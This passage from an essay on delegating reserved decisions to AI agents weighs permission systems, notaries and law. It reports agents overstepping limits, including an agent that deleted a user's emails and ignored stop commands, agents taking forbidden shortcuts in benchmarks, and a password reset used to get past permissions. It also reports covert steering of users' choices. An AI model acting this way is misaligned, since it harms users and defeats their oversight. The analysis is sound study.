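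The strongest argument for these directives is that patients sign them when they can think clearly and object later, when they can't. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that doctors would usually have to enforce them while the patient is probably still legally competent. It is then unclear why the earlier wish should override the later objection. Enforcing a directive later would avoid this problem but may defeat its purpose of starting treatment early.

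Suppose Paul goes further and promises never to overrule his AI agent, because he thinks it makes better decisions than he does. Odysseus bound himself against one known danger, for as long as it took to sail past, but Paul's promise would bind him even when he is calm and well informed. When the company replaces the model, he would owe obedience to one he never chose. He would also give up the option to overrule the agent if he learns from experience that it is worse than he thought. That option is most valuable at the start, when he knows least about the agent.

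The user could limit the promise to times when he isn't competent, but then somebody has to decide when that is. If the agent decides, it can keep its authority by finding him incompetent. A doctor or a relative would be a better judge, as in psychiatry.

These reasons and Mill's argument about slavery make a convincing case that a promise never to overrule an agent should have no effect. Under the Swiss rule, an equivalent promise about a human agent already has none. But the law can allow narrower promises. A man who gambles at night could tell his agent to block transfers to betting sites and to lift the block only two days after he asks. The delay protects him on a bad evening but still lets him change his mind.

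### What people want to keep

Most people will never sign a Ulysses contract, but anyone who uses a personal agent has to decide how much to delegate to it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before, from April to July 2026. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area, for a total of 2,601 judgements. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

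| Area of life | Average |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

People chose "none" in 16 per cent of cases and "the entire amount" in 15 per cent, so most answers fell in between. Mental health stood out because people rejected AI altogether in 32 per cent of answers. On personal finance, 17 per cent wanted to hand over the whole task and 19 per cent wanted to hand over none of it.

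Trust in the agent was the best predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. After adjusting for other factors, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with about half a point more delegation. People also wanted to delegate more if they liked the idea of AI taking the lead, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. They wanted to delegate less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Once the other factors were included, neither privacy concerns nor a task's importance to someone's long-term well-being or identity made a significant difference. Courts, however, often give a decision's personal nature as the reason it can't be delegated. These are correlations, and people may trust an agent more because they already want to delegate.

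Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and humans keep the final say over important decisions. Several written answers fit this conclusion. One participant wanted AI to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Yet only 8.8 per cent of the 2,156 classifiable answers explicitly kept review, approval or final authority for the user. About 48 per cent asked the AI to do the task, and 66 per cent asked for help or collaboration. The low figure doesn't show that the others would give up the final say, because participants were asked only how they wanted the AI to perform the task. The question also went only to people who wanted AI to do at least some of the task, which excluded those most likely to insist on control.

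The participants judged descriptions rather than working agents, and 62 per cent had a positive attitude to AI. None of the 45 tasks was voting, marrying, making a will or selling a home. The survey is therefore better evidence about flights and appointments than about decisions the law reserves for the individual.

Even a perfectly representative survey couldn't settle which decisions people should have to make themselves. Someone may want to plan their own holidays because they enjoy it, which is a good reason for a setting they can change but not for a rule that binds everybody. Someone else may be happy to let an agent vote for them, but their willingness isn't enough to justify it, because the secret ballot also protects other voters from bribes and threats.

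## How reservations are enforced

Paul, who may have to move for a new job, has told his AI agent to answer enquiries about his house but not to accept an offer until he says so. On Thursday evening a buyer emails an electronic contract for $400,000 that expires at midnight. The agent has access to Paul's email and the online service he uses to sign documents. Four layers of protection could stop it from signing.

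| Layer | What it checks | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own conduct | Whether Paul has authorised this step | The developer, through training |
| The permission system | Whether the agent's access allows this step | The agent's supplier and Paul, through settings |
| The receiving institution | Whether Paul himself is acting | A notary and the office that records the sale |
| The law | Whether the signature counts as Paul's | A court, usually afterwards |

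In an American house sale, the owner normally signs a contract that commits them to sell and, some weeks later, a deed that transfers the house. The parties can usually sign the contract online without a witness, but the seller normally signs the deed before a notary. The buyer may therefore hold a contract that a court could order Paul to honour before anyone checks that he is taking part.

### The model's own conduct

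A well-behaved agent would read the contract, remember Paul's instruction and ask him. Relying on the agent's own behavior is the easiest safeguard to put in place, and it can cover situations that nobody listed in advance.

Developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's rulebook as a mix of background values and explicit rules, which OpenAI revises as it learns from use and public feedback. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to take special care over destructive actions, since pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action.

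Microsoft published a draft Humanist Code of Conduct in September 2026. Its overriding aim is to keep humans in meaningful control of AI, and it forbids models to try to evade human oversight (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). According to THE Journal's report on the draft, a model must also fail a task rather than work around the rules. For Paul's agent, that would mean letting the midnight deadline pass. Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

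*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models leave important life decisions to their users. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 3,000 messages from imaginary users and filtered these down to a varied 500. In each message, the user asks the assistant to make a major decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. Models passed the early versions too easily, so the researchers added reasons why the assistant should decide, such as the user's stress. OpenAI's o3 model scored each reply, starting at ten points and deducting for faults.

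The 25 models averaged 39.2 per cent. Anthropic's models scored 59.5 per cent, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8. Models from the same company also differed widely, with o3 at 48.8 per cent and GPT-4.1 at 3.5. Responses typically expressed hesitation but still made a recommendation.

A low score doesn't mean that a model would sign Paul's contract. The test penalises recommendations because these users have promised to follow them, which is a fair concern but a separate one from whether a model would make the decision itself. The models were also answering a single message rather than acting in the world, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier.

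### When instructions fail

Telling an agent to wait for approval guarantees little. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, found this out in February 2026 when she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction when it condensed its working memory to make room for the mail.

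The agent began deleting emails and kept going when Yue told it to stop. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to her computer. When she asked whether it remembered that it needed her approval, it said that it did and that it had violated the rule. That answer is poor evidence of what went wrong, because her question had just reminded it of the rule.

Such failures are common in tests. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks, in areas from travel to finance and health care. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing the job, and which actions go too far. In one, the agent may consult a programming forum about an error but may not post from the user's account. The tasks left the forbidden action possible, but the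 agent could finish without it and could ask a simulated user questions.

They ran four recent models at two levels of reasoning effort, each in three different harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs, with rates ranging from 10.5 per cent for the best combination to 26.6 per cent for the worst. Even among completed runs, 19.1 per cent included a forbidden action. More reasoning made no significant difference overall.

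In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under a benign pressure (23.5 per cent of runs) than when the task contained a malicious instruction (17.6 per cent). Paul's agent faces no attacker, but a deadline and a good offer may be enough to make it exceed its authority.

SmarterArticles also reports that agents overstepped in 20.8 per cent of runs when no direct harm would follow and in 17.9 per cent when it would. Zhang and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant. Paul therefore can't count on his agent to be much more careful just because a mistake would hurt him.

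Zhang and colleagues overgeneralize when they write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They built the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and most errands are less likely to lead an agent to overstep. However, they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed beforehand, so the agents may have overstepped in other ways.

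*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a harsher test of 648 tasks, each with a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. An agent asked to draft a follow-up email, for example, might search a manager's mailbox for extra details. The most capable models overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. For 86 per cent of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the shortcut was usually avoidable. But people who checked a sample of 20 tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70 per cent of them, so the test may be somewhat unfair to the models.

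Cao and colleagues found that better models overstepped more, while Zhang and colleagues found no link between completing tasks and overstepping. The difference is probably due to the weak models in Cao and colleagues' study. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in 2.9 per cent of its runs, but it completed only 27 per cent of its tasks, and an agent that does little has few chances to overstep. Zhang and colleagues compared models that were mostly good at the work.

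Agents overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs in which they consulted the simulated user before finishing, compared with 21.6 per cent of other runs. The link held after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limit is easy to see. Agents asked in only 31.8 per cent of runs, ranging from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Paul therefore can't be sure that his agent will ask unless something other than the model makes it do so.

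### Permissions outside the model

A permission system blocks a forbidden action even if the model loses the rule or reasons its way around it. Yue's agent only needed to read her inbox, so a read-only login would have stopped it from deleting her emails. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar case for APIs, the defined channels programs use to send each other requests.

Paul could give his agent a login that can open and draft contracts but cannot sign them. The signing service would require a code from Paul's phone before accepting a signature. The agent might still get round both measures through Paul's email, for example by requesting a new password for his own account and reading the reset link. An agent with full access to someone's inbox may be able to get into many of their other accounts, whatever its official permissions.

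Limited logins take effort to set up, and many services don't offer them. A user who can choose only between full access and none will often choose full access, because an agent with no access can do nothing. Approval steps can be added, but people who see too many of them may stop reading them.

If the person simply says yes, people can also dispute what that person agreed to. Signed mandates address this by attaching the approval to exact terms. The user's device signs a document with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone later changes even one digit of the price, the check fails.

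Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses three such documents. Suppose Paul asks his agent to buy a washing machine. In the protocol's first release, the main fields were as follows.

| Document | Field | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | Description | Paul's request in plain language, as the agent understood it |
| | Merchants | The shops it may use, or any suitable shop if left blank |
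| | Product codes | The specific products it may buy, if Paul names any |
| | Refundability | Whether he must be able to return the machine |
| | Cart confirmation | Whether he must approve the final purchase |
| | Expiry | When the permission ends |
| Cart mandate | Contents | The machine, price, shop and time limit on the offer |
| | Merchant authorisation | The shop's signature on those terms |
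| Payment mandate | Payment details | The total, payment method, seller and time |
| | User authorisation | Paul's signature, covering both the cart and the payment |

The cart confirmation field determines who makes the final choice. By default it requires confirmation, so Paul sees the machine and the price before he signs. If he turns it off and signs the intent mandate, the agent can buy any machine that meets his conditions, which amounts to standing authority. The first release had no separate field for a maximum price, so a $700 limit would go in the description, where software has to interpret it rather than compare two numbers.

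The shop and the payment companies can check the signatures, so the protection doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. But a valid signature only proves that somebody used Paul's key to approve those terms, not that he read them or was the one holding the phone.

The protocol is for payments and wouldn't cover a house sale, but the same design could. Paul's mandate might name the property, the buyer, the price and an expiry date, and the contract service could refuse any acceptance without it. For such a large decision, the service should not offer an option to turn confirmation off.

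### The notary's office

If the agent gets past its own permissions, whoever receives the document may still reject it. American recording offices generally accept a deed only after a notary or similar official has certified the seller's signature. The notary checks Paul's identity and has him confirm that the signature is his. The recording office usually checks only that the deed is in the proper form, so it would not notice that he never wanted to sell.

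In *Consideration and Form* (1941), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that such formalities serve three functions. They have an evidentiary function, because they leave proof of what the parties agreed. They have a cautionary function, because a solemn procedure makes people stop and think. They also have a channelling function, because a recognised form lets people show clearly that they mean to be legally bound and lets judges easily tell whether they do.

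Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson proposed a similar list for gifts and wills in the same year, in *Classification of Gratuitous Transfers*. They added a protective function, shielding the signer from fraud and pressure at the moment of signing, but doubted that it was still worth much. The witness rules came from a time when people often made their wills on their deathbeds, whereas most people in 1941 made them in good health. Courts were also throwing out honest wills over technical mistakes.

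An AI agent affects each of these functions differently. If Paul's agent signs the contract online, the timestamp and complete record of clicks look like excellent evidence, though they don't show whether Paul thought about the decision. The buyer and a judge can still tell from the form that somebody meant to make a binding contract. But the cautionary function is lost, because a procedure can only make Paul think twice if he goes through it himself.

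Protection against impersonation also becomes more valuable when software can hold someone's passwords, and a witness who watches Paul sign can at least confirm that he was there. This weakens Gulliver and Tilson's objection, which they made mainly with relatives at the bedside in mind.

The timing of a formality matters as much as its strictness. In Germany, a notary must record the contract to sell a house, not just the later transfer. The notary reads the whole contract aloud to the parties and explains its legal effect. Without notarisation, the contract is void unless the sale goes through to registration. Paul's agent could still negotiate with the buyer for weeks, but it couldn't commit him to the sale at midnight. Notary and registration fees typically come to around 1.5 to 2 per cent of the price, or €6,000 to €8,000 on a €400,000 house.

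Owners can sometimes add their own check. In England, they can ask HM Land Registry to put a restriction on their title. The registry will then not register a sale unless a conveyancer (a property lawyer) certifies that the person who signed is the owner. This is close to a reservation that Paul could impose on himself and no agent could switch off in an app.

Waiting periods are another option. American federal law gives people three business days to cancel certain loans secured on their home, though not to cancel a sale. A similar delay for Paul's contract would help only if he heard about it. His agent manages his inbox, so the notice would have to reach him by post or phone.

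Other institutions vary in how well they could detect a substitute. A surgeon talks to the patient before operating, a wedding registrar usually sees the couple, and a polling clerk in Britain checks photo ID. A bank often checks only a username and password, which an agent can supply as easily as the customer can.

Even a face-to-face check can fail. Criminals have sold vacant land by posing as the owner with forged documents, and a notary on a video call may have to judge whether the face on the screen is real. Notaries are also much better at checking identity and willingness than understanding. A notary who meets Paul for ten minutes won't find out what his agent has been telling him about the housing market.

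### Why the layers need to be separate

As an invented example, suppose the agent wrongly tries to complete a sale in one case in ten, the permission system misses one such attempt in 50, and a notary misses one in 100. If these failures are unrelated, a wrongful sale goes through in one case in 50,000.

| | Approval code goes to Paul's own phone | Agent can read the code |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, signed online | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10 |
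| Deed, signed before a notary | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Letting the agent read the code makes a wrongful sale 50 times as likely, because the permission system then stops nothing. Paul might do this without realising it, such as by letting the agent read his text messages to track parcels. The table also shows how exposed the contract is. Better notary checks on the deed would not affect a contract the agent had already signed.

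### The law's refusal

A court can refuse to treat the agent's act as Paul's. This would be simple if the agent had written and signed a will for him, because the law requires him to make his will himself. A house sale is harder because people are allowed to sell their homes through someone else. Paul reserved the decision to sell by his own instruction, and the buyer may not know about that instruction.

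Under American law, a contract to sell land must be signed to be enforceable, but an electronic signature is generally enough. The buyer would argue that the software is only a tool, so its signature is Paul's. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), an article about companies that use bots to copy websites, compares someone who deploys a bot to a builder, who is responsible for whatever their hammer hits.

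The article assumes that bots do only what their deployers program them to do. The overstepping studies make that hard to accept for personal agents, which quite often do things their users have ruled out. Paul chose to use the agent, so it may be fair to make him pay the buyer's wasted legal fees, but it doesn't follow that he should lose his house.

Riedl and Desai note that, for human agents, the law pairs limits on authority with protection for outsiders. A court could apply the same balance to software without calling it an agent. If the buyer reasonably believed that Paul had accepted, Paul's case is weak. If the agent's emails had all stated that only Paul could accept an offer, by calling from his own number, the buyer could hardly claim to have been misled. Such a notice is easy to add, and it also helps with the permission problem, because an honest buyer would wait for the call.

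If the agent somehow completed the deed as well, the outcome could depend on how a court classified it. Under the usual American rule, a forged deed is void, so the owner can recover the house even from an innocent later buyer. If the owner signed the deed because of a lie, however, an innocent later buyer generally keeps the house. A deed that software signed with the owner's credentials doesn't fit neatly into either category. Treating it as a forgery would protect Paul, but a blameless family could lose both their home and the money they paid for it unless they had title insurance.

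The law's refusal also comes late, after Paul has discovered the sale, hired a lawyer and proved that he didn't agree, possibly using records held by the company that supplies his agent. Most of its effect comes earlier, by giving the people who would bear the loss a reason to prevent it. A title insurer that would have to pay for a void deed has good reason to demand a careful notary. The new terms at Citi and Wells Fargo weaken this incentive, since a bank that can charge its customers for an agent's mistakes has less reason to look for them.

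### Who is shut out

Stricter checks also stop people who are making their own decisions. Voters in England first had to show photo ID at local elections in May 2023. The Electoral Commission found that the rule stopped about 14,000 people from voting at polling stations, roughly 0.25 per cent of those who tried. Whether the rule's benefit justifies turning these voters away depends on how much impersonation it prevents, and Britain had recorded very little.

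Requirements to appear in person are hardest on people who live far from an office, work at sea or can't easily leave home. Most American states now let a notary work by video. The notary typically examines an identity document on camera, asks security questions drawn from the signer's records, and keeps a recording. Video helps a seller who is 200 miles from the nearest office, but not one without a reliable connection or an up-to-date passport or licence, and a video call is easier to fake than a meeting in person.

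A ban on software would stop some disabled people from acting at all. A woman with motor neurone disease may write, shop and speak only through a computer that follows her eye movements. If she tells it to sign a contract, the software is more like a pen than a proxy. The same is true for a blind man whose agent reads the contract aloud and clicks the button he asks for. Fingerprint and face scans can also exclude people, so the approval step needs to offer more than one way to approve.

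An institution could treat software that a person uses to communicate like the helper who signs a will for someone unable to hold a pen, and check that the choice is the person's own. Before a woman who spells out her words on a computer sells her house, a notary could visit her or call by video, ask her to name the buyer and the price, and wait while she spells out the answers. If her computer uses AI to finish her sentences, the notary should ask her to switch that off first.

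## How reservations are evaded

Phone codes, approval steps and notaries can show that someone approved a decision, but they are much worse at showing that the person made it. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the outcome). A chief executive who signs whatever the finance department proposes has formal authority but little real authority.

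Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to AI agents in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They discuss decisions inside AI companies, such as whether to release a model, and warn that formal human approval may not amount to a human decision.

Paul has told his agent not to accept an offer for his house without him, but he could lose real authority over the sale even if the agent never disobeys him. He could approve the sale without reading the contract, or choose from options that the agent has framed. Steps he delegated earlier may already have settled the matter. He could also have given the agent blanket authority months ago, or lent it his login.

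### Approving without reading

Long before AI agents existed, people signed things they hadn't read. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the American lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or roughly one a minute throughout his working day.

The law often holds people to documents they signed without reading. In 1962 Rose Gallie, a 78-year-old widow who had broken her glasses, signed a deed without reading it. Her nephew's business associate had told her that the deed gave her house to her nephew. It actually transferred the house to the associate, who mortgaged it. In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the mortgage lender could rely on the deed.

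AI agents can ask for approval far more often than lenders and relatives do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93 per cent of requests, according to an earlier Anthropic figure repeated in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97 per cent.

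A high approval rate may only mean that most requests are harmless, so Anthropic also tested how people respond to a harmful one. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a programming task and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

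Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with that automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and most people would presumably read a contract for their own house more carefully. But the drop within a session is harder to dismiss. Gomes and McPeak, makers of the rival tool Cursor, also write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, though they too are promoting an alternative.

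### How little a habitual yes proves

Suppose a share *q* of the agent's proposals match what Paul wants, and he approves matching proposals with probability *a* and others with probability *b*. The probability that a proposal he approves matches what he wants is *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

The figures below are illustrative and assume that nine proposals in ten match his wishes.

| | Habitual approver | Attentive approver | Careful approver |
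|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a proposal he wants | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Approves a proposal he doesn't want | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that an approved proposal is one he wants | 90.7% | 94.6% | 98.9% |
| Unwanted proposals approved, per 1,000 proposals | 90 | 50 | 10 |

Before Paul answers, there is a 90 per cent chance that he wants the proposal. Because he habitually says yes, his approval raises that chance only to 90.7 per cent, so a buyer or a court that relies on it has learned almost nothing about his wishes.

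The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio *a*/*b*. Anthropic's figures suggest this ratio can be close to 1. If the testers approved ordinary commands 97 per cent of the time, as real users do, the ratio was about 1.12 overall and 1.02 after 50 requests.

Paul's overall approval rate wouldn't show whether he was paying attention. The habitual approver in the table approves 97.2 per cent of all proposals, and a careful approver whose agent was right 99 times in 100 would approve 97.1 per cent.

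With a reserved decision, it matters who decides as well as whether the decision is accurate. If Paul would have approved either a proposal to sell the house or a proposal to keep it, the agent made the decision when it chose which one to propose.

### Choosing from options the agent framed

A person can read everything an agent shows her and still not notice that it left out an option. Suppose Nadia's agent asks whether she would like her knee operation in May or September. She thinks about her work and holidays and picks September. She has chosen the date, but the agent never asked whether she wanted to have the operation or try physiotherapy first.

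In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial of this kind of influence. They asked 50 people with experience in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) to use Claude Code to analyse a farm advice programme run by a fictional cooperative. Participants had to recommend whether to extend the programme to every farm or end it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent.

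Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions that participants had to make. Both options were defensible each time.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms in the programme |
| How to weight them | Equally | By how much they produce |
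| How to compare them | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| What to recommend | Extend the programme | End it |

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that a coin toss determined, for each participant and each decision, which option the researchers secretly told the agent to favour. The agent had to stay honest and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

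On the four analytical decisions, a coin toss determined which option each participant's agent favoured. Participants chose that option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. Participants who had already taken a side switched in 60 per cent of the cases where the agent disagreed. Those with more experience, more education or less trust in AI were not reliably less influenced.

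When participants explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence, but none suspected a coin toss.

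Herdagdelen and colleagues cannot tell whether participants were persuaded by good arguments, which people are entitled to be, or just went along with the agent. But the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and a different coin toss would usually have led to the opposite choice. In 39 per cent of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

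The agent also improved the work. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6 per cent of the analyses done with it and 55 per cent of those done without it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A person who refuses an agent's help to protect their independence may therefore make a worse decision.

The trial probably overstates how far people would follow an agent on a personal matter. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and they had no stake in the fictional cooperative. Nadia, by contrast, knows her own knee. But few people have much practice at choosing an operation or making a will, so they may have no firm view for the agent to overcome.

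Human experts can also miss an influence on their own judgement. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. Both groups' valuations followed those prices equally closely, but the estate agents largely denied the influence, while the students admitted it.

An agent that works against its user can still seem helpful. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment with 233 people that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published in PNAS in September 2026. Participants considered decisions such as which weight-loss medication to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, and rated four options before and after consulting an AI adviser. Two of the three advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and one of those also used known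 persuasion tactics. These two advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 86.8 and 78.9 per cent of participants still called them helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral adviser. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the agent framed the options fairly.

### Decisions that earlier steps have settled

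In the farm trial, the coin toss for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. However, the coin tosses for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it is less certain than the main result.

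A technical choice can settle the recommendation several steps before the analyst writes it, as an invented example shows. Suppose the programme raises crop yields per hectare by 5 per cent, but farmers spend 4 per cent more per hectare to achieve this. Yield per dollar then rises by only about 1 per cent. The programme passes the board's test if the analyst measures yield per hectare, but fails if the analyst measures yield per dollar.

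The same can happen with a house sale, as when the preparations for Paul's move made it expensive for him to refuse. Even without such costs, an agent that has chosen the valuation method, the comparable houses and the local price forecast may have left Paul with only one sensible answer.

Delegating the earlier steps may also leave people less able to judge the result. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent for a data science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and they finished less of the test. The sample is too small to establish how large the effect is.

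### Blanket authority given in advance

People who tire of approval requests often switch them off. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that let it run some commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the requests.

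Suppose Paul's broker sends him a form for every viewing of the house. After approving a dozen, he clicks "don't ask again" for documents from that address. A month later, the sale contract arrives from the same address and his AI agent signs it. The permission covers the contract, but Paul was thinking about viewing forms when he gave it. American law protects people who appoint human agents from some mistakes like this by requiring specific words to grant certain powers. App settings usually have no such requirement.

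People may also grant blanket authority when they are no longer fit to do so. Boni-Saenz notes that Donald Luster may already have lost capacity when he signed the power of attorney that his wife used.

Blanket authority would be less risky if people withdrew it promptly when an agent did badly. An experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) suggests that they are slow to adjust. Participants who saw how an AI performed changed their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as probability theory prescribes. Those with more confidence in the AI's accuracy were more likely to delegate. If Paul's agent made mistakes that should cut his confidence from 90 to 70 per cent, a similar response would leave it at about 80 per cent.

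A user might not notice their agent's mistakes at all. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and AI agents then negotiated for them. Some agents ran on the stronger Opus model and others on the weaker Haiku. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports a clear price gap in Opus's favour, yet the two groups of volunteers gave average fairness ratings of 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 people who used both models, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

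### Lending a login or signature

Someone who lets others sign their name hasn't approved what is signed, even carelessly. Around the time of the American foreclosure crisis, a document company called DocX had temporary workers sign mortgage papers as Linda Green, one of its employees, because her name was short and easy to spell. People eventually noticed that her signature appeared in many different handwritings.

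If Paul lets his agent use his account with the signing service, every document carries the same valid signature and account name, whether he or the agent signed it.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and a party can prove this in any manner. Paul could therefore argue that the signature was not his act. The buyer would answer that Paul had supplied the login on purpose.

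When a person could lawfully delegate a decision, such as a house sale, lending his login may be enough to bind him. It shouldn't be enough for a decision the law requires him to make himself. But the record attributes the decision to him, so someone must first discover that he didn't make it.

### Undue influence

Under the doctrine of undue influence, courts can cancel a gift or contract that a person made willingly because somebody misused their trust. In an English case of 1807, Lord Eldon said that a court should ask "how the intention was produced", as well as whether the person understood what they were doing. The first question also fits a user whose agent has arranged all the options.

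In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given its head most of her property. The order's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. The English Court of Appeal thought the gifts were open to challenge, although the judges did not accuse the head of acting improperly. The woman lost only because she waited about six years after leaving before suing. A court therefore doesn't always need to find a bad motive, which matters for AI because software may be unable to have one.

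English courts can also presume undue influence. Under *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the person challenging a transaction must show that they placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party must then show that the decision was free. A large gift to a financial adviser would call for an explanation, but a birthday present usually would not.

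American contract law is broadly similar. The American Law Institute defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or who is justified by their relationship in assuming that the persuader will not act against their welfare. A person who has let an agent read their email and pay their bills for three years could plausibly claim to have assumed this.

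An AI agent still can't be sued or own anything, so any claim would have to be against somebody else. It would be strongest against a maker that profited. If an agent persuaded a lonely widower to pay its maker $2,000 a month for a premium service, the maker would have the money, and a court could order it to repay him. The maker might argue that the widower trusted the software, not the company. That argument is weak if the company advertised the software as his devoted assistant, though courts would still have to extend a doctrine they developed for relationships between people.

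Under the American rules, a deal influenced by a third party generally stands if the other side acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the influence, and either gave something of value or relied on the deal. Paul's innocent buyer could keep the contract even if Paul's agent had steered Paul into it. A shop that secretly paid the agent's maker to have its products recommended would be in a weaker position than one that knew nothing.

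The farm trial would be even harder to fit into the doctrine of undue influence. The agent was honest, both options were reasonable, and nobody gained from the coin toss. No deal called for an explanation, and the participants would have made poor witnesses because most did not mention the agent when they explained their choices. The doctrine could apply to a maker that exploits its users, but probably not to an accidental bias that shapes millions of decisions.

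Under English law, it is lawful to persuade someone to change their will. A challenger must prove that pressure overcame the testator's own wishes, and courts do not presume that it did. A will might therefore stand even if an AI agent had calmly argued for one heir every evening. In 2025, the Law Commission recommended letting courts infer undue influence when the evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect it. American courts already presume undue influence in many cases where a trusted person helped to prepare a will in their own favour, but an AI agent would not meet that condition because it inherits nothing.

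Voting law is narrower. In Britain, the crime of undue influence on a voter covers threats, intimidation and deception about how an election is run, but not one-sided advice about candidates.

Regulation may reach the makers of agents more directly. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's decisions, where this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if the maker doesn't profit, but it probably doesn't cover honest advocacy for one option.

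### Remedies and their costs

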